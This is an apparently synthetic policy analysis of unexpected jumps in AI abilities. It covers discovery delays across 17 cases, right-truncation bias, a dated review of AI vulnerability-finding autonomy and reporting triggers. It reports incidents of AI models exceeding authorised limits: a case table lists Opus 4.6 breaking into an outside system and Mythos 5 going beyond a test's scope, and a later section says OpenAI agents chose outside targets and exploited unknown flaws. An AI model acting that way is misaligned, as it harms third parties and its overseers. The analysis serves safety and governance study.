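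Commey's theoretical model also covers giving chosen defenders a head start before public release. It helps only if they deploy their protection before the window closes and before attackers find a substitute. Suppose defenders finish at a random time with rate μ, attackers find a substitute at rate λ, and the window lasts for a time τ. With the exponential waiting times that Commey assumes, the chance that the defenders finish first is

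P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Commey's baseline for sophisticated attackers is a rate of 0.95 a year, or an average wait of about 1.05 years. If defenders take 30 days on average (an invented figure), the three windows discussed for the June order would give these chances:

| Window | Attackers take 1.05 years on average | Attackers take 3 months on average |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 37% | 35% |
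| 30 days | 61% | 55% |
| 90 days | 89% | 74% |

The length of the window matters more here than the attackers' speed, because most failures happen because defenders run out of time. This favours telling the chosen defenders early. The calculation doesn't show that 90 days is best, since everyone else waits longer for a useful tool, and it ignores leaks from the chosen group. The real rates are also unknown, and Commey finds that the best release policy depends strongly on the values assumed.

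Most arguments for secrecy apply less to a confidential notice to a government than to publication. A company can describe an ability without handing over the model or listing unpatched flaws, and California already exempts SB 53 reports from its public records law. But officials may leak the information, use it for their own attacks or overreact. The directive of June 12 cut off every customer of two models, including people using them for defence. A company that expects such a response has a reason to delay notice until it is sure.

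A rule requiring developers to report a discovery would also need a clear trigger. Legislators can define an incident by deaths or damage, but whether an ability is surprising depends on what people expected. Developers could record a forecast before training and notify a government when a model exceeds it by an agreed margin. With a margin of 4 points on Anthropic's capability index, Mythos Preview would have triggered a notice, but Opus 4.7 would not have. An overall index could still miss a jump confined to one field, so developers would need separate forecasts for hacking, biology and any other ability the government wanted reported.

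## How long discovery takes and who notices first, case by case

A company can't report an unexpected ability until somebody notices it, so slow discovery delays reports under even the best rule. The table compares 17 cases. Fifteen fit one of the three kinds of jump: an ability new to a model, better use of an existing model, or faster progress. In the other two, a model acted outside the limits of a test.

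The "existed by" column gives the latest date the ability could have begun, usually the day of release or the day staff got access. A dash means no separate date is known.

| Case | Kind | Existed by | First noticed | Confirmed | Known to a government | Public | First noticer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 builds web pages | New ability | May 28, 2020 | July 13, 2020 | – | – | July 13, 2020 | User |
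| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct plays chess | New ability | Sept 18, 2023 | Sept 18, 2023 | Sept 22, 2023 | – | Sept 18, 2023 | User |
| DeepSeek R1 rivals OpenAI's o1 | New ability | Nov 20, 2024 (preview) | By Nov 20, 2024 | Sept 30, 2025 (US evaluation) | By Jan 27, 2025 | Nov 20, 2024 (preview) | Developer |
| o3 locates photos | New ability | April 16, 2025 | By April 16, 2025 | – | – | April 16, 2025 | Probably developer |
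| o3 finds a Linux kernel flaw | New ability | April 16, 2025 | April 16 to May 22, 2025 | By May 22, 2025 | – | May 22, 2025 | Expert user |
| Mythos Preview writes exploits | New ability | Feb 24, 2026 | Feb 24 to 28, 2026 | By April 7, 2026 | About March 31, 2026 | March 26 (leak), April 7, 2026 (results) | Developer |
| OpenAI's agents solve Navier–Stokes | New ability | Sept 4, 2026 | Sept 4 to 8, 2026 | Sept 8, 2026 | – | Sept 8, 2026 | Developer |
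| GPT-3 reasons step by step | Better use | May 28, 2020 | July 2020 | January 2022 | – | July 2020 | Users |
| Claude Sonnet 4 reproduces papers | Better use | May 2025 | By Dec 3, 2025 | – | – | Dec 3, 2025 | Developer's employee |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro solves olympiad problems | Better use | June 17, 2025 | By July 21, 2025 | – | – | July 21, 2025 | Outside researchers |
| Gemini 3 Pro solves visual puzzles | Better use | Nov 18, 2025 | By Dec 5, 2025 | – | – | Dec 5, 2025 | Start-up |
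| Claude Opus 4.5 reproduces papers | Better use | Nov 24, 2025 | By Dec 3, 2025 | – | – | Dec 3, 2025 | Developer's employee |
| Kimi-K2.6 reaches chosen code | Better use | April 2026 | By Sept 2026 | – | – | Sept 2026 | Outside researchers |
| Opus 4.6 breaks into an outside system | Unauthorised act | January 2026 | August 2026 | August 2026 | – | By late Sept 2026 | Developer |
| Mythos 5 goes beyond a test's scope | Unauthorised act | Aug 4, 2026 | By Aug 4, 2026 | Oct 23, 2026 | By Aug 4, 2026 | Aug 4, 2026 | Government evaluator |
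| Reasoning models speed up progress | Faster pace | 2024 | – | April 16, 2026 | – | – | Unknown |
| Anthropic improves its models faster | Faster pace | October 2025 or later | – | Nov 5, 2026 | – | Aug 14, 2026 | Probably developer |

Many of these dates are ranges or limits. Simplifying each range to its midpoint can bias an average. Charniga, Park and colleagues (2024) warn of this problem with the dates of infections and symptoms in *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases*.

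The table needs a separate column for confirmation because early reports can be wrong. The forum post *excerpts and notes on mythos model card* discusses early staff claims about Mythos Preview's research contributions. Without the column, those claims would have appeared in the table as several very fast cases, though all of them were mistaken or exaggerated.

### Delays by kind of jump

In 12 of the 17 cases, the dates give the discovery delay or an upper limit on it, counting from the "existed by" date. Using the longest delay the dates allow in each case, five delays were 17 days or less, four were 34 to 64 days, and three were five to seven months. The median is about five weeks.

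New abilities came to light fastest. A user posted about the chess ability on release day, and Anthropic's security staff noticed Mythos Preview's hacking ability within four days of getting access. GPT-3's ability to write web pages took the longest to notice, at 46 days. But a new ability forms during training, before the count begins, so the true delays are all longer by an unknown amount.

Better uses of existing models took longer to discover, partly because someone must first invent the prompt or scaffold. The delays ranged from at most nine days for Opus 4.5 to more than six months for Sonnet 4. The two Claude delays ended on the same day with the same test, so they reflect when somebody ran it more than how hard the abilities were to find.

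We don't know when either case of faster progress was first noticed. For Anthropic's speed-up, outsiders know only the combined delay from October 2025, which was nine to ten months until the company's own statement and 12 to 13 months until METR's estimate.

Some of the 12 cases are doubtful:

- The tweet about web pages may not be the one that told OpenAI of the ability.
- The Navier–Stokes count starts when the agents began work, although the model may have existed for months.
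- The olympiad problems were new that month, so nobody could have tried them earlier.
- The person who tested the two Claude models works for Anthropic, which may already have known what they could do.
- The Kimi result comes from a study that compared scaffolds on only two models.
- Opus 4.6's break-in was an incident, and it isn't clear that it involved a new ability.

Dropping these seven cases leaves chess, Mythos Preview, the kernel flaw, the visual puzzles and step-by-step reasoning. Their median delay is 17 days and the longest is 64, so they still support the finding that people often notice an ability within days or weeks of getting access. Only two of them are cases of better use, which is too few to show that new abilities come to light faster than better uses.

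All three delays of five months or more disappear as well, although the dates of the break-in itself are sound.

### Who noticed first

Developers or their employees noticed the jump first in eight cases, outside users and researchers in seven, and an evaluator in one. In the remaining case, it is not known who noticed first. Developers were more often first to notice new abilities, while outsiders were more often first to find better uses. One would expect this, because only the developer can try an unreleased model, but after release its staff are a tiny minority of the people experimenting with it.

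The count probably understates how often developers notice first. Users tend to post about a surprise at once, while a company may keep one private for months, so the first public report may come from a user even when the developer already knew. OpenAI had selected chess games by player strength for a related model before anyone posted about gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's chess ability. GPT-3's ability to write web pages is the only case where someone inside the developer, Dario Amodei, has said that it learned of the ability from a user.

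The one case in which an evaluator comes first, Mythos 5's, concerns the model's conduct and not a new ability.

No ministry, regulator or intelligence agency is known to have noticed first in any of the 17 cases, although AISI is part of the British government. Agencies could have noticed something and kept it secret. Fourteen of the cases have no separate date for when a government knew, and the other three are too few to rank governments by speed.

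Who notices first also affects when most of the delay occurs. When a user finds an ability, nearly all the delay comes before the discovery, because the user publishes it at once. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed the ability within four days of starting internal use and announced it 38 to 42 days after noticing. The public waited about as long in both cases: 46 days from OpenAI's paper to the tweet about web pages, and 42 days from the start of Anthropic's internal use to its announcement.

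### Why slow discoveries are missing

The table can include only abilities that somebody has already found, so its delays are shorter on average than the true ones.

To see how large this bias can be, suppose developers release two models every month for 36 months. In each pair, one model has a surprise that people find after one month and the other has a surprise that takes 24 months to find, so half of all surprises are fast.

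By the end of the 36 months, people have found the fast surprise in all 35 models released in the first 35 months, but the slow surprise only in the 12 models released in the first 12 months. So 35 of the 47 visible cases, or about 74%, are fast. The average delay among the visible cases is 6.9 months, although the true average is 12.5.

Epidemiologists call this right truncation. They face it early in an outbreak when they estimate the incubation period, the time from infection to symptoms, because someone infected yesterday appears in the data only if their symptoms came on very quickly. *Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks* (Overton, Stage and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect using data up to January 20, 2020, on 65 people who had caught COVID-19 in Wuhan.

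| | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Average incubation period | 3.49 days | 4.69 days |
| Time by which 99% of cases show symptoms | 10 days | 14 days |
| Chance that symptoms take more than 14 days | 0.06% | 0.75% |

The average rose by about a third, but the chance of a very long delay rose more than tenfold. Later data on 162 people, with a cut-off of February 9, support the correction. The corrected average for that group was 4.84 days, close to the earlier corrected figure.

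*Hospital length of stay for COVID-19 patients* points out that the bias is worse when the number of new cases is growing, because a larger share of cases are recent. If the number of models released doubled every year in the example above, about 87% of the visible surprises would be fast. Charniga and colleagues report that in a fast-growing epidemic with long delays, ignoring truncation can understate the average delay by up to 50%.

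Overton and colleagues correct for truncation by asking how likely each observed delay was, given that it had to be short enough to see. If an ability began at time t and the data end at time T, the probability of an observed delay d is

f(d) / F(T − t)

Here f(d) is the probability of that delay among all cases, and F(T − t) is the probability that a delay is no longer than the time elapsed so far. In the invented example, only fast surprises can have come to light in a model released six months ago. Half of all surprises are fast, so F is 0.5 and the formula gives 0.5/0.5 = 1, meaning that any surprise found so far is certain to be fast. Finding a fast surprise in such a model is therefore no evidence of how common slow ones are. For a model released 30 months ago, F is 1, and the cases found are split evenly between fast and slow.

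Only older models can show how often discovery is slow. Of the 17 cases in the table, 13 date from November 2024 or later, so none of those could yet have a delay much longer than two years. GPT-3 has been available for more than six years, and both of its cases came to light within 64 days, which is mildly reassuring.

The comparison with disease fails for models that people have stopped using. A doctor can wait for symptoms to appear, but nobody is still looking for new abilities in these models, so no correction based on the discovered cases can account for the ones that were missed.

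A better study would start from models instead of discoveries. Researchers could list every major model released in one quarter and follow each for two years, including those that produce no surprises. Charniga and colleagues recommend this forward approach for diseases and ask researchers to publish estimates with and without the correction for truncation. The drawback for AI is that the results would come two years late and describe models that few people still use.

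### A review that dates each level of hacking skill

Software security already has something close to a systematic record. In *SoK*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) reviewed evidence on how well AI systems find, prove and fix software vulnerabilities. They collected about 53,000 sources, used AI agents to read and score the most relevant ones, and checked the results themselves. The final map has 128 dated steps, 85 of them based on direct evidence from real software.

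Each step has a level of autonomy, from A0, where the system contributes nothing, through A4, where it completes the task on a given target without human help, to A5, where it chooses its own targets. A level counts only if most of the results hold up. The review also records whether the system was available only inside a lab, to selected partners, to the public, or as open weights that anyone can download.

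| What a system did without human help | First system of any kind | First public system | First open-weight system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found flaws, with most reports correct | June 2025 | November 2025 | April 2026 |
| Found flaws as reliably as an expert | August 2025 | May 2026 | October 2026 |
| Did so in code that experts had examined for years | May 2026 | Not yet | Not yet |
| Wrote fixes, with most of them correct | October 2025 | October 2025 | August 2026 (inferred) |

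Systems were therefore finding real flaws on their own at least six months before Anthropic's staff first used Mythos Preview. That fits the earlier evidence that the model's jump was mainly in exploiting flaws.

The first date depends on how much evidence one requires. The June 2025 date comes from the company XBOW, whose agent submitted reports to the bug-bounty site HackerOne. The programmes there judged 72% of 886 closed reports to be genuine, but XBOW's staff had reviewed the reports before sending them. If only results with checkable details or independent confirmation count, the milestone moves to August 2025, when a system for Android apps confirmed 97% of the flaws it had reported. This stricter rule causes a larger shift for systems that check their own fixes without help, from October 2025, based on the developers' claims, to September 2026.

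These dates record when somebody published enough evidence of an ability, which can be well after the ability first existed. Lbath and colleagues date Mythos Preview's success on heavily examined code to May 2026, two to three months after Anthropic's staff began using the model. The lags between columns measure the time between demonstrations, and Lbath and colleagues treat them as upper bounds on how long the abilities took to spread. Some lags depend heavily on one source. The nine-month lag before a public system matched an expert at finding flaws could be as short as a week without the earliest source at one end.

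The models themselves seem to spread faster. Z.ai released the open-weight GLM-5.3 in August 2026, four months after Anthropic gave partners Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's comparison on browser flaws, GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 12% of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%. Across twelve security benchmarks, open-weight models matched the scores of closed ones about eight months later (plausible range 5.4 to 10 months).

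The highest level on the map, A5, came to light through accidents. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing targeted outside systems without human direction and, over days to weeks, found and exploited unknown flaws in them. Hugging Face, one of the affected companies, and METR both confirmed this. No evaluator had set out to measure whether the agents would choose their own targets.

Lbath and colleagues also looked for the effects of AI in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, which received 89,749 new records from January to October 2026, compared with 39,638 in the same months of 2025. An outsider could have seen from this increase that something had changed. But only 2.4% to 2.8% of the records from each quarter of 2026 name an AI system as the finder, so an outsider couldn't tell from the catalogue which model made the difference or when its ability began. The time from disclosure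 to the first known attack hasn't noticeably shortened, so anyone who watched only for faster attacks would have missed the change.

### What grows during a delay

While one model's ability goes unnoticed, developers keep releasing stronger models. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as Kinniment and colleagues estimate, they grow by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) over a delay of t months. The last column uses the older doubling time of seven months for comparison.

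| Delay | Example | Growth at 3.6 months | Growth at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days | Longest estimate for noticing Mythos Preview's hacking ability | 1.03 times | 1.01 times |
| 42 days | From its internal use to its announcement | 1.3 times | 1.15 times |
| 7 months | From Opus 4.6's break-in to its discovery | 3.8 times | 2 times |
| 12 months | About the time from October 2025 to METR's finding on Anthropic | 10 times | 3.3 times |

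The unnoticed model doesn't improve during this time unless somebody finds a better way to use it, but the best models available by the time people learn about it would have longer horizons. Starting from 27 hours, the best horizon would reach about 35 hours after 42 days and about 104 hours after seven months.

These factors depend only on the doubling time. If the 3.6-month figure were off by 10%, which is more than ErnestScribbler found in any version of the reanalysis, growth over seven months would be between 3.4 and 4.5 times. But if METR's human completion times were all wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, each model's horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. Horizons grow by far less than that during a 42-day delay, so testers could not reliably detect the growth by comparing two models' horizons measured on different sets of tasks.

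A longer horizon also doesn't mean proportionally more danger. A model that can handle tasks four times as long isn't four times as good at hacking or biology, because Fithian found that the scale is uneven and because horizons are measured mostly on software tasks.

In the seven months before Anthropic discovered the break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6, the company released Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and gave selected outsiders access to Mythos Preview and then Mythos 5. By the end of the month in which it discovered the break-in, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which wrote browser exploits almost as often as Mythos Preview.
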